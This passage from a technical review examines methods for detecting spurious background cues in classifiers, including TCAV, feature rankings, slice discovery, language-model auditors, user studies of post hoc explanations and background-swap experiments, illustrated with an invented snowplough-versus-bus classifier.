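Suppose the layer has just two units, one for snow and one for blades, and v is (1, 0). If the score rises by 3 for each unit of snow and by 2 for each unit of blade, S is 3. If the score doesn't depend on snow, the gradient is (0, 2) and S is 0. But if the snowy examples were all ploughs and the others all buses, v would point towards blades as much as towards snow, at about (0.71, 0.71), and S would be 1.4 even if the score didn't depend on snow. To avoid this, Delzer and Bender compute v from pictures of a single class, such as ploughs with and without snow.

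They also describe a simpler vector, from later work by Pahde and colleagues, that is less sensitive to noise. It is the covariance of the activations with the snow label, divided by the label's variance. When the label is yes or no, this equals the average activation with snow minus the average without it.

TCAV can test a suspicion about snow across the whole dataset, but only after somebody has thought of snow as a possible confounder and found examples of it.

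### Looking through a network's strongest features

People can look for an unknown confounder among the features a network has already learned, which nobody had to name in advance. The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called neural features, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of them. If people can recognise what a feature responds to, they can look through the features that matter most to "snowplough" and notice that one responds to white ground.

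Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this for 232 ImageNet classes. They used a network that had learned to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its pictures, because the features of such a network tend to correspond to things that people recognise. They defined the importance of a feature for a class as

importance = average activation × weight,

where the average runs over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class. If a snow feature has an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5, it adds 3.0 to the plough score on average.

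In one study, crowd workers judged a classifier's five most important features for each of 232 classes. For each feature, five workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever it responded to. When a heat map covers two things, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it, the exaggerated versions show which one the feature responds to. The workers then said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature.

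Judging five pictures was enough to label many more. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the 65 pictures that most activated a feature and asked workers to compare those with the strongest and weakest activations. For about 95% of the features, the two groups showed the same thing. Singla and Feizi caution that the method might miss cues that have no specific location in the picture, because neither heat maps nor exaggerated pictures would make them visible.

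Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and then used the features to sort the pictures. Their score for a picture x is

spuriosity(x) = average over the class's spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. In the county, suppose a snow feature is 1 for ploughs in snow and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation 0.22, so a plough in snow scores +0.23 and a plough on bare ground −4.36. Sorting the 500 ploughs would put the 25 exceptions at the bottom of the list, although nobody had recorded them.

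For each class with a spurious feature, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten validation pictures that scored highest on that feature and the ten that scored lowest. All 89 models did worse on the low-scoring pictures, typically by 10 to 30%. The gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models, and the average correlation between two models' gaps across the classes was 0.69. This suggests the training pictures determine which shortcuts a network learns more than its design does, so searching one network for shortcuts can reveal a good deal about others trained on the same data.

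For some classes, the effect was reversed. Networks were 54.2% less accurate on "car wheel" pictures that showed a lot of car bodywork than on those that showed little, because bodywork is also evidence for the various classes of car. Many of the high-scoring pictures in such classes had doubtful labels, since another object was at least as prominent as the labelled one. Sorting pictures by score can therefore reveal labelling problems as well as shortcuts.

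The method also found unplanned cues in well-known datasets. Researchers had long used CelebA's hair-colour task to study gender as a confounder. Wang and colleagues fitted one new layer on top of their existing features and found that some features responded to faces instead of hair. The strongest examples included people of one skin colour, and the weakest included people of another. They inferred that a classifier would probably make more mistakes on blond people with brown skin, but did not measure this. In UTKFace, a face dataset not built to contain a shortcut, they found that a suit and tie served as a cue for "male" and the colour pink as a cue for "female".

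### Features that vary within a class

*Spurious Features Everywhere* searches for combinations of features instead of single ones. Its method, neural PCA, multiplies each feature by its weight for the class, so that the results are contributions to the class score, and finds the directions in which these contributions vary most among the class's training pictures. If ψ(x) is the list of contributions for picture x, ψ̄ is its average over the class and v is one of these directions, the direction adds

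α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v)

to the score. The values of α for all the directions, plus a constant, add up to the class score exactly.

A program took the 128 directions with the most variation in each class. For each direction, it started from a plain grey picture and altered it to raise α. It kept the ten directions whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher then marked a direction as spurious if its generated picture and the five training pictures with the highest α all mainly showed something other than the class object, and the heat maps highlighted areas outside the object. The labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person removed the doubtful cases.

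| Search | Classes | Candidates per class | Spurious features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 5 | 160, in 93 classes |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 630, in 357 classes |
| *Spurious Features Everywhere* | 1,000 | 10 | 322, in 230 classes |

The researchers found that one direction for "freight car" responded to graffiti and one for "fireboat" responded to jets of water. To check the graffiti direction, they sorted nine million photographs from another collection by α. Of the 625 photographs with the highest α that their network classified as freight cars, 179 contained no freight car, yet three other networks also classified them as freight cars. Jets of water also appear with fountains, but in the training pictures they appear more often with fireboats, so networks labelled many fountains as fireboats.

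The count of 322 is lower than 630 partly because the rules were stricter. A feature had to be strong enough to suggest the class by itself, whereas Wang and colleagues counted anything that wasn't part of the object. Yet the longer list did not include the graffiti or the bird feeder for "hummingbird". When the researchers applied neural PCA to the network used to make the longer list, the bird feeder appeared among the top five directions, whereas the five most important single features all picked out much the same kind of hummingbird picture.

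Neural PCA may have the opposite weakness. It separated the bird feeder easily because the feeder appeared in some hummingbird pictures and not in others. A cue that is almost always present varies very little. If a snow feature is either 0 or 1, its variance is 0.25 when half the plough pictures contain snow, 0.05 when 95% do, and zero when all of them do. Real snow would vary in depth and extent, but the method should still be weakest when the cue appears in every picture of the class. A ranking by average contribution would put such a cue near the top.

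Another problem with single features is that one feature can respond to several unrelated things, because 2,048 features have to serve 1,000 classes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those things. It learns to reconstruct the activations from a much larger set of units while keeping only a few units active for each picture, in the hope that each unit will respond to one recognisable thing. An auditor could then rank the units by their effect on a class, as Singla and Feizi ranked features.

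### Malamutes and huskies

Researchers can also extract concepts from the pictures automatically and inspect them afterwards. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) take up to 60 pictures that a network assigns to a class and keep the parts of its internal activations that count towards that class. They split these into six recurring patterns and show the pieces of photographs that best match each one.

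To test the six patterns, they stacked the best piece for each into one picture and asked the network to classify it. They used only pieces from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. ResNet-50 still recognised the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For instance, it classified one stack as a basketball, although the pieces came from pictures it had classified as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. The pieces evidently contain much of what the network uses, whether or not that is part of the object.

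The method worked poorly for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, whose six patterns looked virtually the same. The network gave the malamute stack a score of 0.14 for "malamute" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog". Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for the two breeds, and used it to pick out patterns that favour one breed. The new stack scored 0.50 for "malamute".

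Comparing two classes directly is a good way to look for a background cue, because it removes the features they share. For the county, comparing ploughs with buses should reveal snow quickly, since shared features such as wheels and windows would be removed.

### Starting from the mistakes

Slice discovery instead looks for groups of similar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The best-known method is Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It describes each held-out picture by its coordinates in a network trained on pictures and captions, its correct label and the classifier's prediction. It then fits clusters to all three together, so that the pictures in a cluster look similar and the classifier makes similar errors on them. Because captions have coordinates in the same space, Domino can also suggest phrases that fit a cluster, such as "a bus in the snow".

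This method requires a correct class label for every held-out picture, but no label for the background. Wrong class labels would make its results misleading, as with the clerk who labelled every plough without its blade as a bus.

Clustering a classifier's mistakes also requires enough mistakes to form a cluster. The county's test set has only about five buses in snow, which would be very few to cluster. If the set had no exceptions to the usual pairing of snow and vehicle, there might be no mistakes at all. Singla and Feizi chose their features without looking at errors because a network can classify every picture correctly by relying on a spurious feature.

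Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, met the same limit with a method that compares two heat maps of each picture. One map shows which parts of the picture led to the prediction. The other is meant to highlight the features that reliably belong to the class. It comes from a small model, one per class, that learns to predict when the classifier will be wrong. The method flags a picture when the two maps differ greatly. On ImageNet, the flagged pictures included rackets that the network recognised by the tennis court. In a set of AI-generated pictures, the network recognised trains by the railway tracks. When Dammu and Shah searched for more pictures that activated the same feature, some showed tracks with no train visible.

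The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test pictures in each of three datasets. Many of the flagged pictures repeat the same few cues, but Dammu and Shah did not measure how many flags a person would confirm. They acknowledge that if a background has no counterexamples, the small model may learn it as a reliable feature of the class. The two maps would then agree, and the method would not flag the picture.

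### Asking a language model for suspects

A language model can propose candidate cues in words, so nobody has to interpret clusters and features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the whole search for confounders that affect text classifiers. Its main test used sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset where the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

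Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read batches of training examples without their labels and suggest surface patterns. The model wrote each pattern, such as the presence of the word "never", as a short program that could check any text for it. The researchers ran the programs on 5,000 examples and kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, after correcting for the large number of tests. The odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high in examples with "never" as in those without it.

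A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier using it. The next step was therefore to take examples that contained the pattern but had a different correct label, and check whether the classifier still gave them the associated label unusually often. A language model then edited the pattern out of the text to test whether the prediction changed. Of the ten patterns that reached this stage, the tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two standard language networks. Both were trained on the same data, but RoBERTa did not rely on some of the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. The method confirmed no patterns on a separate task, judging whether reviews were positive.

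A vision-language model would have to do the checking for photographs. Ravuru and Srivastava mention one such project from 2025, SpurLens, which compares accuracy on pictures with and without a naturally occurring cue. They object that this measures correlation rather than the cue's own effect, since pictures with the cue may also differ in other ways.

The county could still use the first stages. If a model answered "Is there snow on the ground?" for all 1,000 photographs, the odds ratio between snow and ploughs would be (475 × 475) / (25 × 25), or 361, which would put snow at the top of the list. The county could then compare the classifier's accuracy on the 25 buses in snow with its accuracy on the 475 on bare ground. A classifier that relied on snow alone would label all of the first group as ploughs and none of the second, while one that recognised buses by their shape would be about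 equally accurate on both groups.

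## Do explanations still work when the user does not know what to look for?

Delzer and Bender doubted that anyone who didn't already know the confounder would have found their clusters. A person looking at heat maps or concepts faces the same difficulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers that depended on a cue they had planted. A post hoc explanation describes a classifier after training, without changing it.

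### Planting the cue

They used three sets of pictures: hand X-rays in five stages of growth, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added a cue to the training pictures of one class, for example a tag reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other cues were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but people may well overlook the blur.

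A planted cue is only useful for the test if the classifier depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues measured this with a spurious score:

score = P(the model predicts class j with the cue added | it predicted another class without it),

where j is the class that carried the cue in training. For snow, the county would take pictures that its classifier labels "bus", add snow, and count how many become "snowplough". The classifier that weighed snow and shape correctly would score 1, because snow decides all its answers. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. They left out models in between, so their results are about near-total dependence and near-total independence.

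Calculating this score requires knowing the cue. The researchers used it only to establish the right answer before they looked at any explanations.

### Attribution maps with a tag and with a blur

They tried four kinds of attribution map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive values as it works back through the network. They compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three measures:

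- **Known cue (K-SSD):** how closely the spurious model's map of a picture with the cue matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern (CCM):** how closely the spurious and normal models' maps match on pictures without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who saw only such pictures would have no reason to suspect the spurious model.
- **False alarm (FAM):** how closely the two models' maps match on pictures with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as guilty as the spurious one.

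The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
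| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

For someone who knows about the tag and looks at a tagged X-ray, the maps work reasonably well. They work badly for the blur, even when the person knows about it. Zhou and colleagues had tested several attribution methods in 2021 on both visible cues and cues that are hard to see. As Adebayo and colleagues report, they also found the methods ineffective when the cue was hard to see. (The exact figures for blur need some caution. An appendix to the 2022 paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on the hand X-rays, and doesn't explain the difference.)

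False alarms were common. In a variant of the third measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 for plain gradients, while the spurious model's own maps scored 0.71. By this measure, the model that ignored the tag looked slightly more dependent on it than the model that relied on it. The tag's sharp edges and strong contrast may be enough to make a gradient map highlight it. *Feature salience* (2026) supports this idea with tests on watermarks and lightness. It concludes that explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out, not by how informative it is for the task.

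I find the middle measure the least convincing.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag, even though by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different on untagged X-rays. The conclusion may be right, since a person with a single classifier has no normal model to compare it with, and an unusual map need not look wrong. But to establish this, one would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ when only the random seed changes.

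The measure also assumes that the person never sees pictures containing the cue. Anyone who opened a few heat maps of the county's ploughs would see plenty of snow, just as Dietterich's team saw the bubbles around their insects. But they might not recognise the snow as a problem.

### TCAV with the wrong list of concepts

TCAV, which measures a class's sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies, did better on false alarms. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues supplied six concepts that a radiologist would use, including the wrist and three sets of finger joints, and added the planted cues. TCAV distinguished the spurious model from the normal one when they tested the tag or the stripes, but not when they tested the blur.

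They then left out the planted cue and compared only the medical concepts. The scores did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal models on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. The scores may still have differed, but a user would have little evidence for telling the models apart. If the county tested only "blade", "wheels" and "windows", it would probably not learn whether its classifier relies on snow.

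A related method called ACE does not need a list because it cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. It can only identify something that the segmentation separates from its surroundings. Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Influence functions

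Another kind of explanation points to training pictures. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test picture would change if a particular training picture counted for slightly more. Koh and Liang introduced the method to deep learning in 2017. For a test picture t and a training picture i, the influence is

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i).

Each ∇ℓ is the gradient of that picture's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative influence means that giving the training picture more weight would reduce the loss on the test picture.

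The invented county shows how this works. Take a classifier with a single parameter w, whose log-odds for "snowplough" are w in snow and −w on bare ground. Training sets w to ln 19, or 2.94. At that value the gradient is −0.05 for each of the 950 typical pictures and 0.95 for each of the 50 exceptions, and H is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. For a new bus in snow, which also has a gradient of 0.95, the influences are:

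| Training picture | Number | Influence on the new bus in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (plough in snow, bus on bare ground) | 950 | −0.95 × (−0.05) / 0.0475 = +1 |
| Exception (bus in snow, plough on bare ground) | 50 | −0.95 × 0.95 / 0.0475 = −19 |

A ranking by helpfulness would put the 50 exceptions first, and someone looking through them could well notice the snow. In Adebayo and colleagues' tag example, every training picture in the chosen class had the tag, so the class contained no such exceptions.

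Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. For all three planted cues, including the blur, more of the spurious model's top-ranked training pictures contained the cue when the test picture did too. To find a cue this way, a person must choose a test picture that contains it and then notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common.

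The identical class metric, a standard check, is the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the test picture's own class. People usually take a high share as a sign of a sensible model, but the share was higher for the model that relied on the spurious cue than for the normal one. If the county's classifier were given a picture of a plough in snow and the top-ranked training pictures were other ploughs in snow, most people would find that reassuring, even if the classifier was relying on the snow.

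### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

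| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, people who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The researchers judged that no method led these participants to reject the model conclusively. With a hint, only TCAV users rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

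The one-point difference is some evidence that explanations made people more cautious. The paper marks all three lower medians as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV users also rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, so "ineffective" in the paper's title is a little strong if it means the explanations had no effect. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an official undecided about a classifier might order more tests before using it.

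But the difference doesn't show that anybody found the cue. People who saw influential pictures also gave the normal model a 3, so their caution had nothing to do with the fault. Participants who had a hint but no explanation rated the spurious model a point higher than the normal one. Since a gap that size can appear in the wrong direction without any explanation, a one-point gap in the right direction isn't strong evidence. A few changed answers can also move a median on a five-point scale from 4 to 3.

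The same caution applies to TCAV's success. TCAV users rated the two models one point apart both without a hint (4 against 3) and with one (3 against 2). The hint lowered both ratings, which took the spurious model below the middle of the scale. That is consistent with people needing to know the cue, but also with the hint making TCAV users more suspicious of everything.

### Is the information there after all?

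Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the earlier measures were hard to interpret and could hide how much information explanations contain. Similarity between heat maps and similarity between lists of concepts have different units, so they are not comparable. The measures also have no natural zero. Heat maps that Cardozo and colleagues made from pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between two random images, so the result must depend heavily on the details of the maps and the calculation.

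Their alternative replaces the human judge with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and has to say whether the model behind it was spurious or clean. If the judge is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D,

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and clean models produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real judges fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues used the judge's accuracy as the score. Guessing gives 50%, and the pure-noise heat maps scored 51%.

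The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type and was tested on explanations from the other 30. Each cell below gives the judge's accuracy on all pictures, followed in brackets by the accuracy on pictures that had no cue and came from a class that had no cue in training.

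| Picture set and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% (59%) | 89% (86%) | 72% (58%) |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% (69%) | 88% (83%) | 71% (60%) |
| dSprites, noise | 72% (61%) | 80% (71%) | 74% (65%) |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% (100%) | 68% (62%) | 60% (56%) |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% (100%) | 87% (84%) | 72% (64%) |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% (98%) | 70% (65%) | 57% (57%) |

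Every figure is above 50%. On 3dshapes, almost any single heat map was enough for the judge to identify whether the model was spurious, even when the picture had nothing to do with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in such maps that a person could use, and conclude that explanations often contain information people can't perceive.

The bracketed figures make it unclear what the judge had learned. Cardozo and colleagues also built ideal heat maps, which highlight the stripe when a spurious model uses it and the shape otherwise. On unrelated pictures, the ideal maps of spurious and clean models are identical, and the judge scored 49%. The judge scored higher with real heat maps on these pictures, so it must have used something other than a highlighted cue. Perhaps learning a shortcut changes how a network processes every picture, or the two training sets left some other difference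 in the networks that the judge detected.

The judge was trained on 70 models that depended on the exact cue in question and were labelled as such, an advantage the county wouldn't have. The experiment shows that explanations contain traces of a shortcut, but a judge trained on stripes might not recognise the traces of snow. The result doesn't contradict the user study, in which people had no such training.

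### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies offer little further evidence that people can spot misleading cues by looking at explanations without a hint, but they suggest that programs can find some visible cues that nobody has named.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures as examples of what the AI treated as similar. Features the AI had used, such as the person's distance from the tracks, were the same in all five pictures, while other features varied. A repeated background therefore meant that the AI had relied on scenery irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures.

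Participants gave the AI an average of 60.1 points out of 100 when the distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied, which is sensible. The averages were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a significant difference. Of the 59 participants, 40 hardly distinguished between repeated and varied backgrounds, 14 preferred the repeated ones, and 5 preferred the varied ones. When the distance varied, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

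Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered the easier question of whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger, and ignored the rest. If so, five pictures of ploughs in snow would look like a good explanation for a sixth. The participants were novices and the AI was simulated, so experts with a real classifier might do better. But a background shared by every picture is easier to notice than a subtler pattern, such as all the pictures coming from the countryside.

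Other recent user studies don't settle the question because they test something different. *DEXTER* (2025), which explains classifiers with generated pictures and text, had 100 online participants assess how well its pictures matched what a classifier attends to. The results don't show whether those participants would have rejected a faulty classifier.

Automated auditors are more promising. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model tools to query a classifier, retrieve its highest-scoring pictures, and generate or edit new ones. The agent proposes a cue, tests it, and records a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then describes new scenes with and without the cue, and an image generator draws them. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent starts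 again, using what it has learned. In one run, it first concluded that a model responded to teddy bears in educational settings, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependences of 18 kinds, including backgrounds, colours and materials. Its conclusions improved over repeated rounds and were better than those of agents that stopped after one. On real models, it found that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, recognised teachers by their classrooms, and that a pedestrian detector relied on crosswalks. Like Adebayo's uninformed participants, the agent didn't know which cue to look for. But every model in the benchmark had a planted dependence, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a dependence in a model that has none. The planted dependences were also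 artificial. A program lowered an object detector's score whenever the chosen attribute was missing, which may be easier to discover than a shortcut a network has learned by itself.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in models that retrieve pictures for a text query. A captioning model describes every picture, and a program compares how often each thing appears among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection. For example, one model ranked smiling faces too highly for the query "good". Captions are often wrong, but Parent and colleagues prove that

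expected observed shift = (α − β) × true shift,

where α is the chance that a caption mentions snow when there is snow, and β is the chance that it does so when there is none. The direction of the shift is therefore right on average as long as α is larger than β. The proof assumes that both rates are the same among the top-ranked pictures as elsewhere, which might fail if the captioner mentions snow more readily next to a plough.

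The method could easily miss the snow if applied to the county's classifier. Snow is in 95% of the plough pictures, so its share among the top-ranked ploughs can rise by at most 5 points. With α at 0.80 and β at 0.02, a 5-point rise would be observed as a shift of 3.9 points, and Parent and colleagues normally omit shifts below 5 points from their graphs. Ranking the buses by their "snowplough" score would work much better. If the top 25 were the 25 buses in snow, snow's share would rise from 5% to 100%, and the observed shift would be about 74 points.

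The method recovered planted cues, including a greyscale tint that has no location for a heat map to highlight. The cues it found also predicted which pictures a model would rank highest, with an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, Parent and colleagues cite the 2022 findings on unknown and invisible cues as an open problem. The method can't list a slight blur as a cue if the captioner doesn't mention it.

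Checks against human labels have a similar limit. *SpurLens* (2025) used a program to measure the size of a cue's effect for 20 object-cue pairs, and the results had a correlation of 0.988 with those calculated from human labels. This is good evidence that a program can measure a cue once it is on the list, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete.

Automated auditors may also rely on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that link images and text. When only model size changed, larger versions gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average but lost 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings. The language model behind Li and colleagues' agent is not one of these models, so the result is only a warning. But if a captioner has learned to associate snow with ploughs, it might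 describe a snowy bus as a plough, and the county would lose a picture that could reveal its classifier's shortcut.

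## Can changing the background show that the classifier depends on it?

To find out whether a classifier depends on the snow around a bus, someone has to replace the snow with bare ground and run the classifier again. A heat map can highlight the snow, but it doesn't show how the classifier would have labeled the bus without it. Pfungst also changed the conditions and repeated the test when he studied Clever Hans. This is easier with pictures than with a horse, because two pictures can show the same bus with only the snow different.

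Adding or removing snow in a photo of a bus gives better evidence of whether the classifier depends on snow than comparing photos of different buses with and without snow. The buses in snow might also be smaller or dirtier, or the light might be duller, and any of these could explain a difference in the classifier's answers. An edit that changes only the snow keeps these other factors the same.

### An invented snow test

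Suppose the county picks 100 photographs of buses on bare ground, all of which its classifier labels "bus". Someone covers the ground with snow in an image editor, and the classifier labels 62 of the edited pictures "snowplough".

Snow may not have changed all 62 answers. Editing leaves traces, such as a seam around the wheels or a missing shadow, and the classifier may be reacting to those. The county therefore edits the 100 originals again and replaces exactly the same area with gravel. After this control edit, the classifier labels 8 of the buses "snowplough". The estimated effect of the snow is

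P("snowplough" | snow edit) − P("snowplough" | control edit) = 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54,

or 54 percentage points. Both edits use the same photographs, so the 95% confidence interval depends on how far the two sets of changed answers overlap. It is about 44 to 64 points if the snow also changed all eight answers that the gravel changed, and about 41 to 67 if it changed none of them.

Gravel is a good control only if the classifier doesn't associate it with either vehicle. If gravel appeared mostly under buses in the training pictures, the classifier would keep answering "bus", which would hide the effect of the editing traces. A plain white surface would be worse, because the classifier might treat it as snow, as with LIME's white patches. Repeating the control with wet asphalt and dry grass would show how much the estimate depends on the surface chosen.

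The 54 points measure how the classifier responds to snow, not how often it will fail. An effect of this size adds about 2.7 mistakes per 100 buses if 5% of buses stand in snow where the county uses the classifier, and 27 if half of them do. Both figures assume that the classifier treats painted snow like real snow. The 62% alone corresponds to the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, which has no control edit.

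Adding snow to pictures of buses won't reveal every kind of dependence on snow. A classifier that labels a picture "snowplough" only when it contains both a blade and snow would still label every edited bus correctly. The county would also have to remove the snow from its plough pictures to detect this dependence, and count how many the classifier then labels "bus".

### Swapped backgrounds

The best-known experiment with a control of this kind uses ImageNet-9, a set of test pictures in nine broad classes such as "dog", "vehicle" and "insect". In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them on to other backgrounds. The new background came from another picture of the same class in one version, and from a picture of a randomly chosen class in another. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ImageNet's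 1,000 classes and the other on the nine broad ones.

| Test pictures | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the first and last rows, but the network trained on 1,000 classes loses 13.9 of those points even when the background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure dependence by the difference between the last two rows, which is 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 for the other. They could not explain why the two networks differ. Preliminary tests did not support the obvious explanations, which were the first network's finer classes and its larger number of training pictures.

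This measure is biased slightly low if the random backgrounds come equally from all nine classes, because one in nine then matches the object's class. If none matched, the gap would be about an eighth larger.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the objects. Networks trained only on backgrounds got 40% to 50% of the pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class. That doesn't prove that an ordinary classifier uses that information. The two networks in the table, which were trained on complete photographs, provide better evidence. When a piece of the background covered the object, the nine-class network still got 43.6% right and the other got 17.8%.

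Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects have some background that makes a network give the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead networks on ordinary pictures. But a single insect background could mislead a network on up to 52% of the objects that weren't insects, which suggests that some backgrounds are misleading in general, not just with particular objects. Their estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly is probably too high. They counted every picture that a network got right in its original form but wrong after the object was pasted onto a random background, and the cutting and pasting must have caused some of those mistakes.

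In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested newer networks on objects placed against real scenes, textures, plain black or white, and random noise. They also rated how well the objects in each class remained intact after being cut out. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost on real backgrounds.

| Network | Loss, all classes | Loss, classes with the best cut-outs |
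|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| Vision Transformer, large | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 9.5 | 4.9 |

The most robust network loses about half as much when the cut-outs are better. Poor cutting may explain the difference, though objects that are easy to cut out may also be easier to recognise. These losses are measured against unaltered photographs, so they include the damage from editing, which Xiao and colleagues subtracted.

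The results also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Across all the networks, accuracy on rugby balls fell from 95.6% to 15.4% on real backgrounds, while accuracy on tractors rose from 71.4% to 83.0%. Among the classes with the best cut-outs, "Eskimo dog" improved by about ten points, perhaps because the original pictures contained clues that suggested similar breeds. In a test like this, the county's classifier could lose a modest amount of accuracy on average and still fail on nearly every bus in snow.

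### Photographs from unusual places

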